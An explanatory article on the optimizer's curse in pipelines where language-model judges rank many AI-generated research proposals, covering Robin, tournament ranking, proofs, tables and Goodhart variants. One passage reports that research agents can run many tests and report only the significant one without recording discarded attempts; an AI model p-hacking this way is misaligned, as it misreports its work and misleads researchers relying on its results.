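# The optimizer's curse when choosing among many AI-generated research proposals

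## How AI-generated research proposals are produced, rated and chosen

When someone rates several options with some error and picks the highest-rated one, that option is on average worse than its rating. This happens even if each rating is unbiased on its own. Decision analysts, who study how organisations compare projects and investments, named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Researchers have recently begun using large language models to write research proposals cheaply. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. Systems built around them produce dozens or thousands of proposals on a single question. No laboratory can carry out all of these proposals, so some must be chosen, and in many of these systems a language model makes the choice.

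The steps are much the same everywhere. A *generator* (a model or a person) produces *n* candidates, which form the *candidate pool*. A *judge* (a model, a person or a test) gives each candidate a *rating*. The pipeline keeps the one or few highest-rated candidates, and somebody carries them out. Sometimes the outcome shows, months later, how good a chosen candidate was, but people almost never learn how good the others would have been, because nobody tried them.

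### Robin, a pipeline with two tournaments

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline in enough detail to follow step by step. Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, searches for new uses of existing drugs. The team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026).

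Robin makes two choices in sequence, using OpenAI's o4-mini to generate candidates and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them, both models from early 2025. For the first choice, its literature-search component reviewed 151 papers, and the system proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a report on a laboratory test that could model it. The judge compared all 45 possible pairs of reports, since Robin runs every pair when there are 25 candidates or fewer. The winner was a test of how well cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, engulf and clear debris. For the second choice, the system reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this clearing, with a report on the merits and limitations of each. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, of which Robin drew 300 at random, so each drug came up about twenty times.

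In these comparisons the judge picks a winner from each pair of drugs without scoring either one. The Bradley–Terry–Luce statistical model then converts the wins and losses into ratings. In this model, each candidate has a positive strength, and a candidate of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). A drug three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three comparisons in four. The ratings are the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses.

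The researchers tested only the five top-ranked of the 30 drugs in the laboratory in that round. One of the five, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called rho kinase. Given the data, the system proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. Ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, had the strongest effect.

Ghareeb and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 for ten drugs picked at random from the 30. When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the judge's instructions from the experts' own comparisons of Robin's drug candidates, so some agreement was by design. Consistency also doesn't show that the choices were right, and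 the experts' 61% is a modest standard to match. Only testing the 25 remaining drugs could have shown whether the tournament ranked the best ones highest.

Such tournaments are now common. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an "idea tournament" inside its Co-Scientist system, which ranks hypotheses by Elo, the chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Google's *Gemini for Science* offers researchers a prototype based on the same tournament. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a rival approach, classes Co-Scientist as a search for whatever an internal language-model judge scores highest, with laboratory validation outside the system. A survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, points out that debate scores, Elo rankings and simulated reviewers all consist of one model grading another.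 More matches make the ranking more stable, but they add no new kind of evidence about whether a hypothesis is true.

### The ideation agent of 2024

The method of generating far more ideas than needed and then ranking them predates Robin. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built such an agent at Stanford for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, to compare its ideas with those of human experts. The study covered seven topics in natural language processing, including factuality, coding and safety.

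For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and ranked them by relevance. It then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly to produce 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt included six worked examples, ten randomly chosen papers, the titles of the ideas already produced and an instruction to avoid repeats. Si and colleagues generated as many ideas as possible because they expected only a small fraction to be good, and they planned to find those afterwards. Many ideas were repeats despite the instruction. The researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discarded any idea too similar to an earlier one, which left about 200 of the 4,000. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off, so a longer run would have added little.

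To choose a model for ranking the remaining proposals, they collected 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rewrote them as proposals, and asked models which paper in a pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. The agent compares proposals in pairs because models did poorly when asked for a score directly. It ranks them in a Swiss-system tournament with five rounds. In each round, a proposal is paired with another that has a similar number of points, and the winner gains one point, so final scores range from zero to five.

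The 49 top-ranked proposals went to expert reviewers. One of the researchers also picked 49 by hand from the agent's output, and only 17 of these were among the tournament's top 49. But *EvoSci* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating agents, still ranks ideas with this method. It tells a model that a top conference accepted one idea in a pair and rejected the other, and the winner gets one point.

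### Five proposals on a table

Suppose a laboratory has five proposals, and a judge rates each from 1 to 10. A proposal's *true value* is the score it would get if the laboratory carried it out and evaluated it completely, which no real laboratory would do for all five. Its *rating error* is its rating minus its true value.

| Proposal | True value | Rating | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
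| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| E | 7 | 9 | +2 |

The judge here is neither generous nor harsh on average, since ratings and true values both average 6. A laboratory that follows the ratings still picks E, expecting a 9 and getting a 7, and passes over C, the best of the five. The difference of 2 between the expected and actual value of E is the *overstatement*. Showing that such disappointment is typical takes an argument about averages over many pools, not a single table.

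The table also shows how much the ratings are worth as a guide. The standard deviation of the true values across the pool is s, and that of the rating errors is e. The true values lie 0, −2, 2, −1 and 1 away from their average. The squares of these distances add up to 10, and dividing by five gives a variance s² of 2, so s is about 1.4. The errors give the same sum, so e² is 2 as well. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true differences:

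r = s²/(s² + e²) = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5

Half of the spread in these ratings reflects real differences between the proposals and half is error. The formula holds when errors are unrelated to true values, as they are in the table. Reliability ranges from near 0, for a judge whose ratings are unrelated to true value, to 1, for a judge who makes no errors.

Reliability depends on the pool of proposals as well as on the judge. If the five proposals had been closer in true value, with s² at 0.5 and the same errors, r would have dropped to 0.2. A generator that writes many proposals of nearly equal merit therefore makes the same judge's ratings less reliable.

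In practice nobody has the second column. People have to estimate reliability indirectly, for instance from how often independent judges agree.

### Proposals and results

A *proposal* is a plan that nobody has carried out, and its rating is a forecast. A *result* is the score from a finite test, such as a benchmark of 500 questions or a measurement on a few wells of cells. The rating and the result both differ from the true value, but for different reasons.

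Robin both proposed ripasudil and analyzed data from the experiment that tested it. Its data-analysis component found that treated cells cleared 7.5 times as much debris as untreated cells, while a human analyst working on the same experiment found 1.75 times. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar, apart from a background correction that made little difference, so most of the fourfold gap is unexplained in the paper. Both analyses found an improvement, but a test in cells is far from showing that a drug works in patients. Ripasudil was also the strongest of the compounds tested, so even its measured effect may be an overestimate.

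Collecting more data, such as more cells, more questions, or more runs of a program from different random starting points, usually shrinks the error in a result. Asking a judge about the same proposal again helps much less, because it averages out random variation in the judge's answers but not any consistent error. Often there is also nothing to check the judge's forecast against. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton contrast mathematics and software engineering, which have clear measures of success, with research on the risks of future systems, where evaluation relies on human opinion.

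In the Stanford study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each item into two halves and measured how well one half's ranking predicted the other's, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 71.9% for the ICLR submissions, whose reviewers had seen finished experiments, and 56.1% for the untested ideas. They attribute the lower agreement on the ideas mainly to the missing results. The Claude judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time on those ideas.

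Because trying again is so easy, an agent can run many tests, metrics or random starting points and report the one that gives a significant result. Ding and colleagues call this p-hacking and observe that a typical pipeline keeps no record of the discarded attempts. Careful researchers can do a milder version of this without meaning to. Si and colleagues chose five tournament rounds after trying one to six on the same ICLR papers. Five gave the widest gap in review scores between the top ten papers and the bottom ten, 1.73 points, against 0.95 for four rounds and 1.30 for six. Because they picked the best of six noisy scores, 1.73 is probably somewhat too high.

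### Why cheap generation moves the difficulty to the choice

Writing a proposal used to take enough time and money to limit how many were written. The 49 human experts in the Stanford study spent an average of 5.5 hours on one idea each, for a fee of 300 dollars, while the agent wrote 4,000 per topic. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) says the research literature treats generating candidates as largely solved, and that the harder problem now is deciding which of many plausible ones are correct.

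Carrying out an idea has not become as easy as generating one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on it. Its developers generated about ten ideas per paper to get one that worked; human reviewers rejected some, and others failed to beat the original method. The same report cites a larger system, DeepScientist, which produced about 5,000 distinct ideas. Of these, 21, or roughly one in 240, led to what its developers counted as genuine innovations. The share of good ideas may have been higher, because untested ideas could not be counted.

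When so few ideas are good, even an accurate judge would recommend mostly bad ones. Suppose one idea in 240 is good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ideas and rejects 90% of the bad ones, which is far better than the judges described above. Out of 5,000 ideas, it would pass about 19 good ones and 500 bad ones, so fewer than one in 25 of the ideas it recommends would be good.

Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, concludes that scientists will spend more of their time on selection and evaluation, since models multiply the hypotheses that need testing without making laboratory work cheaper. He wants people to keep making the choice because only people can answer for it. That is a fair argument about responsibility, but leaving the choice to people does not remove the error. Robin's experts changed their minds on 39% of repeated pairs, and a person who picks the top proposal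 from a long list is as exposed to an overstated rating as a model is.

Some fields mostly avoid this problem. In parts of mathematics, a program can check a proposed construction exactly and with little effort, and Ding and colleagues note that the main difficulty there is still finding the candidate. Most proposals for experiments have no such check. A laboratory that picks the top-rated proposal from a large AI-generated pool must decide how much to spend on it based on little more than its rating. It needs to know how much the rating is likely to overstate the proposal's true value, and whether a correction or a better use of its testing budget would remove that error.

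## Why the top-rated proposal disappoints even when ratings are fair

The laboratory that picked proposal E expected a 9 and got a 7. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that the top-rated choice falls short of its rating on average, even if every rating is fair.

"The Optimizer's Curse", a paper from Duke University's business school, was written for decision analysts, who usually recommend the alternative with the highest estimated value. It defines an alternative's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Finding that figure might cost millions of dollars, while the client pays perhaps 50,000 dollars for a study that produces only an estimate.

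### What counts as a fair rating

Suppose a judge rates the same pool of proposals again and again, with fresh errors each time. Write v_i for the true value of proposal i and x_i for its rating. The ratings are *conditionally unbiased* if, whatever the true values are, each proposal's rating averages out at its own true value:

average of x_i, given v_1, …, v_n = v_i, for every proposal i

Conditionally unbiased ratings must be right on average for proposals of each true value, which is stricter than being right on average across the pool. If the true values in a pool average 6, a judge who gives every proposal a 6 is right on average across the pool, but rates a proposal worth 8 two points too low and a proposal worth 4 two points too high.

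If the ratings are conditionally unbiased, proposals worth 7 get an average rating of 7. People who read a rating as a forecast assume that proposals rated 7 are worth 7 on average, which doesn't follow. In a pool where most proposals are worth 4, many of those rated 7 will be 4s that the judge happened to overrate. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of the ratings, which aims to make proposals with an adjusted rating of 7 worth 7 on average.

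### The proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the full three-line argument. Here, "top" means the proposal with the highest rating and "best" means the one with the highest true value. These may be different proposals.

1. x_top − v_top ≥ x_top − v_best. The best proposal is worth at least as much as the top-rated one, so subtracting its value leaves less.
2. x_top − v_best ≥ x_best − v_best. The top-rated proposal has at least as high a rating as the best one.
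3. The average of x_best − v_best is zero, because the ratings are conditionally unbiased.

The overstatement is the top-rated proposal's rating minus its true value. It is never smaller than the rating error of the truly best proposal, and that error averages zero, so the average overstatement cannot be negative.

In the table of five proposals, E had the highest rating and C had the highest true value. E's rating of 9 was 2 above its own true value of 7, but only 1 above C's true value of 8. C's rating of 7 was 1 below its true value. The judge underrated the best proposal in this pool but would overrate it in others. Over many pools, the errors on the best proposal would cancel out, but the errors on the top-rated proposal would not.

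The chosen proposal's rating error averages more than zero, even when each proposal's error averages zero, because the ratings determine which proposal is chosen. Proposal E's error averages zero over all the times the judge rates it, but the laboratory picks E only when its rating beats the others, and E's error tends to be positive on those occasions. The error of the proposal with the highest true value still averages zero, because that proposal is the same however the ratings turn out.

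The proof holds for any number of proposals and any distribution of errors, and the errors need not be independent of each other. The average overstatement is positive if there is any chance that the best proposal gets a lower rating than another one, and zero otherwise.

The proof also shows which kinds of unfairness matter, because line 3 uses only the best proposal's rating. If a judge rates everything one point too high, the average overstatement is at least one point. If a judge tends to underrate the best proposals in particular, perhaps because they look strange, the theorem no longer guarantees any overstatement, but the laboratory then has the worse problem of passing over its best ideas.

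### Three proposals of equal value

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. To find the size in the simplest case, Smith and Winkler consider three alternatives that all have a true value of zero. The judge's ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Choosing the top-rated alternative means taking the largest of three random draws. All three ratings fall below zero only one time in eight, so the top rating is too high seven times in eight. To find its average, Ben-Haim starts from the probability F(x) that a single rating is at most x. The top rating is at most x only if all three are, which has probability F(x)³. A rating at level x is therefore 3F(x)² times as common among top ratings as among single draws. This factor is below one for the lowest 58% of ratings and above one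 for the rest, which raises the average of the top rating to 0.85.

Since the true values are all zero, the expected overstatement is also 0.85. It grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the judge's errors, so if that is 2 points on a ten-point scale, the best-rated of three equal proposals will look 1.7 points better than it is, on average.

Smith and Winkler repeat the calculation for pools of one to ten equal alternatives:

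| Number of alternatives | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations of the rating error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

These numbers are the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, written κ(n), and are accurate to within about 0.01. With a single proposal there is no selection and so no overstatement. The second proposal adds 0.56, the tenth adds only 0.06, and κ(n) keeps growing, but more slowly, in larger pools.

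### When the proposals differ in value

The expected disappointment is greatest when the proposals are equally good, because rating errors alone then decide which one comes first. If one proposal is much better than the others, it will usually get the highest rating, and luck will have contributed little to its win. To see how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the proposals differ more, Smith and Winkler gave three alternatives true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at one.

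The figures Smith and Winkler printed in 2006 for this case are wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, attributing it to an error in their simulation model. At a separation Δ of 1.0, the expected overstatement is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old figures.

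The table below gives the corrected overstatement and the probability of choosing the best alternative for some of the separations. The last column, calculated directly from the same assumptions, is the average true value the decision maker loses by not always picking the best alternative.

| Separation Δ | Expected overstatement | Probability of choosing the best | Average value lost through wrong choices |
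|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The overstatement shrinks slowly as the gaps in merit between proposals grow. When each proposal's true merit is one standard deviation of rating error above the next, the judge picks the best one almost three times in four, but the winning rating is still too high by more than half a standard deviation on average. The overstatement becomes small only when the gaps reach two or three standard deviations. A generator that writes many proposals of similar merit produces pools like those in the upper rows of the table, where the gaps are small.

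The correction does not identify the simulation error, but the wrong numbers match the top rating minus the true value of the *best* alternative (the middle step of the proof). At a separation of 1.0, the top rating averages about 1.22 and the best alternative is worth 1, a difference of 0.22. But the decision maker does not always choose the best alternative. The chosen one is worth about 0.68 on average, so the average disappointment is about 0.54.

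### A rating that is too high and a choice that is wrong

The 0.32 between the two figures is the value lost through wrong choices, so the overstatement in any pool splits into two parts:

overstatement = (top rating − value of the best proposal) + (value of the best proposal − value of the chosen one)

People often confuse the overstatement with the second part, the value lost by not picking the best proposal. In the five-proposal table, the overstatement of E was 2, and the laboratory lost 1 by not choosing C. The proof shows that the first part averages zero or more, so with conditionally unbiased ratings the average loss from wrong choices cannot exceed the average overstatement. It can be much smaller. With three equal proposals, the overstatement is at its largest, but the laboratory loses nothing because all the choices are equally good.

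The statistician Andrew Gelman also separates the choice from the forecast in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In his account, the optimizer's mistake is using the winning estimate as a forecast, not making a bad decision. Someone who has only the ratings, and no reason to think one is noisier than another, can usually do no better than take the top-rated proposal. In that case, the Bayesian adjustment would lower the expectation without changing the choice. If some ratings are noisier than others, it can change the choice too.

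An inflated forecast still does damage, because people use it for other decisions. A laboratory that funds only proposals worth at least 8 would have funded E because of its rating of 9, though it should not have. The error also inflates the estimated value of a whole plan. Gelman's post describes a decision tree in which chance determines which of several situations the planner faces, and in each one the planner picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Averaging these estimated payoffs over the situations overestimates the value of the tree. When the payoffs of several choices are added together, so are the overestimates. Suppose a research programme has ten questions, and for each one the laboratory picks the higher-rated of two equally good approaches. The estimated value of each choice is too high by 0.56e on average, so the programme's total is too high by 5.6e on average.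 Unbiased errors would partly cancel over ten questions, but these tend to be overestimates.

People do not seem to allow for this. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (*Psychological Science*) reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the alternatives they chose. In an experiment by Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova, described in the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at the listing sheets of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most and then estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high. The participants did not own the houses and had not argued for them, so the familiar explanation that people talk themselves into liking their own choices is hard to apply.

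### Where the idea came from

Others had described the effect before Smith and Winkler named it. Brown (1974) raised it in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates*, published in the *Journal of Finance*. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, credits Brown and Smidt (1979) with noticing why companies' forecasts for the projects they adopt look too optimistic. Companies never adopt the projects with low forecasts, so the forecasts that happened to be too low drop out of the record. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened "postdecision surprise."

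Managers had other explanations for disappointing investments. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman of financial officers at large American companies, in which 80% said that revenue forecasts for proposed investments were overstated. Of these officers, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Both explanations can be true of real companies, but honest and experienced forecasters would also have produced a record of disappointments, so the record alone doesn't show that forecasters were dishonest or inexperienced.

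Gelman published a related paper with Rogard and Lu in 2007, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", without knowing of Smith and Winkler's. It covers many separate choices between two options, while Smith and Winkler's covers one choice among many. Gelman counts three citations of his paper by others in almost twenty years, and he partly blames its title.

### The winner's curse in auctions

The winner's curse is an older and better-known effect with nearly the same name. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about it in 1971. Several oil companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts' estimate, and the estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner tends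 to have overestimated. It may pay more than the tract is worth, or make a smaller profit than it expected.

Thaler describes a classroom version in which Bazerman and Samuelson held 48 auctions, selling jars of coins and paper clips to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Three unbiased estimates of one tract behave like the ratings of three proposals with the same true value, and the highest is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. But in an auction several bidders estimate the value of one object, while a laboratory may have one judge rating many proposals. The laboratory also has no rivals and pays no price that depends on its rating. Thaler points out that when an auction has more bidders, a company must bid more to win but should also trust its estimate less if it does win. A laboratory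 with a larger pool of proposals only needs to trust its top rating less.

Thaler adds that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because they would lower their bids to allow for it. A rational decision maker can likewise lower the forecast for the chosen proposal, but its raw rating remains too high. The term "winner's curse" has since come to be used for the optimizer's curse too, even where there is no bidding. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) uses it for the best-performing policy in a randomised trial.

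### Accepting everything above a bar

A laboratory does not avoid the problem by accepting every proposal that clears a set rating, say 6, instead of ranking them. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, showed that accepting a prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold also leads to systematic overvaluation, even with no rival bidders and no other options to compare. The name comes from "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. Marks regards this curse as more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse.

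Suppose a proposal's true value is 5 and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The proposal clears a bar of 6 only when the error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time, and its rating then averages 6.5. The ratings that clear the bar are too high on average because the bar removes the low ones. This also happens when the true value is above the bar. A proposal with a true value of 7 clears the same bar 84% of the time, with an average rating of 7.3. Raising the bar increases the overstatement. The proposal worth 5 rarely clears a bar of 7, but when it does, its rating averages 7.4.

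A higher bar can still make sense to keep out proposals that are worse than what the laboratory already does. Rasmusen gives an example in which current practice is worth 100 and new projects are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 15 as well. The company should then adopt a new project only if its estimated value is at least 110, because projects with an estimate of 110 are worth only 100 on average. Rasmusen argues that some of American managers' caution is therefore rational, though critics had called them timid for demanding implausibly high returns from new investments. The case for demanding more from new projects disappears if the value of current practice is an uncertain estimate too.

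All this assumes that a higher rating signals a better proposal on average, which is true when values and errors both follow normal distributions. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows that this can fail even when ratings are unbiased, so that a stricter bar lowers the average value of the proposals that pass. Suppose a pool has 10 good proposals worth 7, which the judge always rates correctly, and 90 speculative ones worth 4. The judge rates each speculative proposal 3.5 nine times in ten and 8.5 one time in ten, so its ratings are fair because they average 4. With a bar of 6, the 10 good proposals and about 9 speculative ones pass, and their average true value is 5.6. With a bar of 8, only the 9 or so speculative ones pass, and the average drops to 4.

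## How rating error and the number of candidates set the size of the gap

Smith and Winkler's examples had a handful of alternatives with fixed true values. A generator that writes hundreds of proposals is more like a random draw, with a few good proposals, a few bad ones and most in between. If the true values and the judge's errors follow normal distributions, a short formula gives the expected overstatement from the spread of true values s, the spread of rating errors e and the number of candidates n.

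### The normal model

Suppose the true values have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the judge's errors have mean zero and standard deviation e. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the true values and of each other. The formula then follows in three steps.

1. The ratings also follow a normal distribution around μ. Each one is a true value plus an independent error, so the variances add up and the ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
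2. The highest of n standard normal draws is κ(n) on average, so the top rating lies √(s² + e²)·κ(n) above the pool average.
3. Proposals with a rating of x have an average true value of μ + r(x − μ). Only s² of the ratings' variance comes from true values, so only the fraction r of any lead over the average is real. This also holds for the top-rated proposal, because the other ratings carry no information about its true value.

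Averaged over many pools, the top-rated proposal (the pick) therefore has:

rating above the pool average = √(s² + e²) · κ(n)

true value above the pool average = r · √(s² + e²) · κ(n)

overstatement = (1 − r) · √(s² + e²) · κ(n)

If all the proposals are equally good, s and r are zero and the overstatement is e·κ(n), as in Smith and Winkler's table of equal alternatives. When errors are much larger than the differences between proposals, halving the errors roughly halves the overstatement. When errors are much smaller than those differences, the overstatement is close to e²κ(n)/s, so halving the errors cuts it to about a quarter.

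Animal breeders have used the second formula for decades. When a farmer breeds from the cows with the highest milk yields, the daughters beat the herd average by only part of their mothers' lead, because some of that lead came from feed or luck. Breeders call the inherited fraction heritability, which corresponds to r. Hu and Tang (2026) draw this parallel in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version.

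### How slowly κ(n) grows

Theoretical papers often replace κ(n) with √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two converge as n goes to infinity, but at realistic pool sizes the approximation is too high.

| Candidates n | κ(n) | √(2 ln n) | Approximation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
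| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |

Hu and Tang, whose loops choose among four candidates at a time, warn against the approximation for this reason. A laboratory that used the approximation to correct the top rating in a pool of ten would subtract too much.

Each tenfold increase in the pool adds less to κ(n) than the one before. κ(n) rises by 0.97 from 10 to 100 candidates, by 0.73 from 100 to 1,000, and by 0.61 from 1,000 to 10,000. A pool needs nearly 600 candidates to have twice the κ(n) of a pool of 10.

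### A good judge and a poor one

Suppose s is 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation of true value. If a judge's errors vary as much as the proposals' true values, then e is 1 and r is 0.5. The best-rated of 100 candidates has an expected rating √2 × 2.51 = 3.55 above average. Its expected true value is half of that, 1.77 above average, so the rating overstates it by the same amount.

If the errors are three times as large as the differences between proposals, e is 3 and r is 0.1. With 1,000 candidates, the laboratory's top rating is √10 × 3.24 = 10.25 above average, but only a tenth of that is real, so the proposal's true value is about 1.02 above average. Compared with the first laboratory's pick, its rating is almost three times as far above average, while its true value is a little over half as far above average.

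The table shows both judges at four pool sizes, with all figures measured from the pool average.

| Candidates n | Rating of pick, e = 1 | True value of pick, e = 1 | Rating of pick, e = 3 | True value of pick, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

In this model, a larger pool gives a better pick on average, whatever the judge's errors. The pick's true value rises slowly, though, and the overstatement grows in the same proportion. With the poorer judge, going from 10 to 10,000 candidates adds about 0.7 to the true value and about 6.6 to the overstatement. Ten candidates with the better judge give a slightly better pick than a thousand with the poorer one.

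Larger rating errors also raise the top rating while lowering the true value of the proposal that receives it. A laboratory that compares two judges by their top ratings would therefore prefer the less accurate one.

Near the top of the list, the order of the ratings is weak evidence of which proposals are better. When s and e are both 1, the correlation between ratings and true values is 0.71 across the whole pool, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of ratings. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that the correlation among proposals rated above a cutoff falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, even though their average true value keeps rising. They call this the benign case. For a laboratory with money for five experiments, a rating in the top 1% is good evidence for a proposal, but ranking first rather than fifth adds little.

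### A test of the formula

Hu and Tang checked the formula on test results, where more data can approximate the true value. They had Qwen language models rewrite the models' instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. They scored all four rewrites from each round on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection. They then split these questions at random, used a small part to pick the best rewrite from each round, and measured its lead again on the rest.

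The winner's lead over the average of its round was much larger on the questions used for picking than on the other questions. When the researchers picked on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained on the other questions, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and between 8 and 256 questions, a formula that assumes normally distributed true effects predicted the remaining fraction with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of true effects reduced the error to 0.034.

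The normal formula overstated reliability in settings with many extreme effects. Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, and a few were disastrous. The formula probably overstated reliability because disastrous rewrites widen the spread of true values, which raises r, but avoiding them doesn't help a judge tell the decent rewrites apart. A few absurd entries in a pool of research proposals would cause the same problem, because the judge's success in rejecting them would make its ratings of the rest look more reliable than they are.

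### Regressional Goodhart

AI safety researchers know this effect as a form of Goodhart's law. In the law's popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is *regressional Goodhart*, in which the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise.

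*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best one. The paper describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, because the chooser can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much to discount the measure. In the normal model, for example, a chooser who knows μ, s and e can calculate the pick's expected true value from its rating.

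In *extremal Goodhart*, selection favors extreme cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a judge may have learned that detailed proposals are better, which is true of ordinary proposals, and then give its highest rating to an absurdly detailed one. Discounting every rating by the same factor doesn't solve this, since the highest-rated proposal may be worse than a moderately rated one.

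### When errors have heavy tails

The normal model also fails when very large errors are more common than it predicts. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle and has a standard deviation of 1.73. A judge whose errors follow this distribution overrates a proposal by more than 10 points about once in 940 ratings. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, that would happen about once in 250 million ratings.

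Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with s = 1. Direct calculation gives the expected true value of a proposal at several ratings, all measured from the pool average:

| Rating | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 0.16 |

With normally distributed errors, a very high rating usually means that a good proposal also got a generous error, because two moderately unusual events are more likely than one extreme event. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error, which could have happened to any proposal. Generating more proposals can then make the choice worse. In a pool of 1,000, the top rating is typically around 12, and the top-rated proposal is about a third of a standard deviation better than average. In a pool of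 10,000, the top rating is around 25, but the proposal is only about half as far above average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true values and have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, then the average true value of everything rated above a bar returns to the pool average as the bar rises. Very strict selection then does almost no better than picking at random. If errors are independent of true values but have light tails, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value above the bar grows without limit.

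These theorems are about accepting every proposal rated above a bar, but they also apply to picking the best of n. The top-rated proposal is equivalent to a random draw from all possible proposals that rate higher than the runner-up. The runner-up's rating rises as the pool grows, so a larger pool has the same effect as a higher bar.

A scale that stops at 10 rules out errors of 25 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic version of the curse. But it also limits what a larger pool can add. Once several proposals have a 10, the judge cannot tell them apart, so the pick is worth, on average, the same as any other proposal rated 10. If most of those 10s are due to rating error, the pick will usually be mediocre, however large the pool is.

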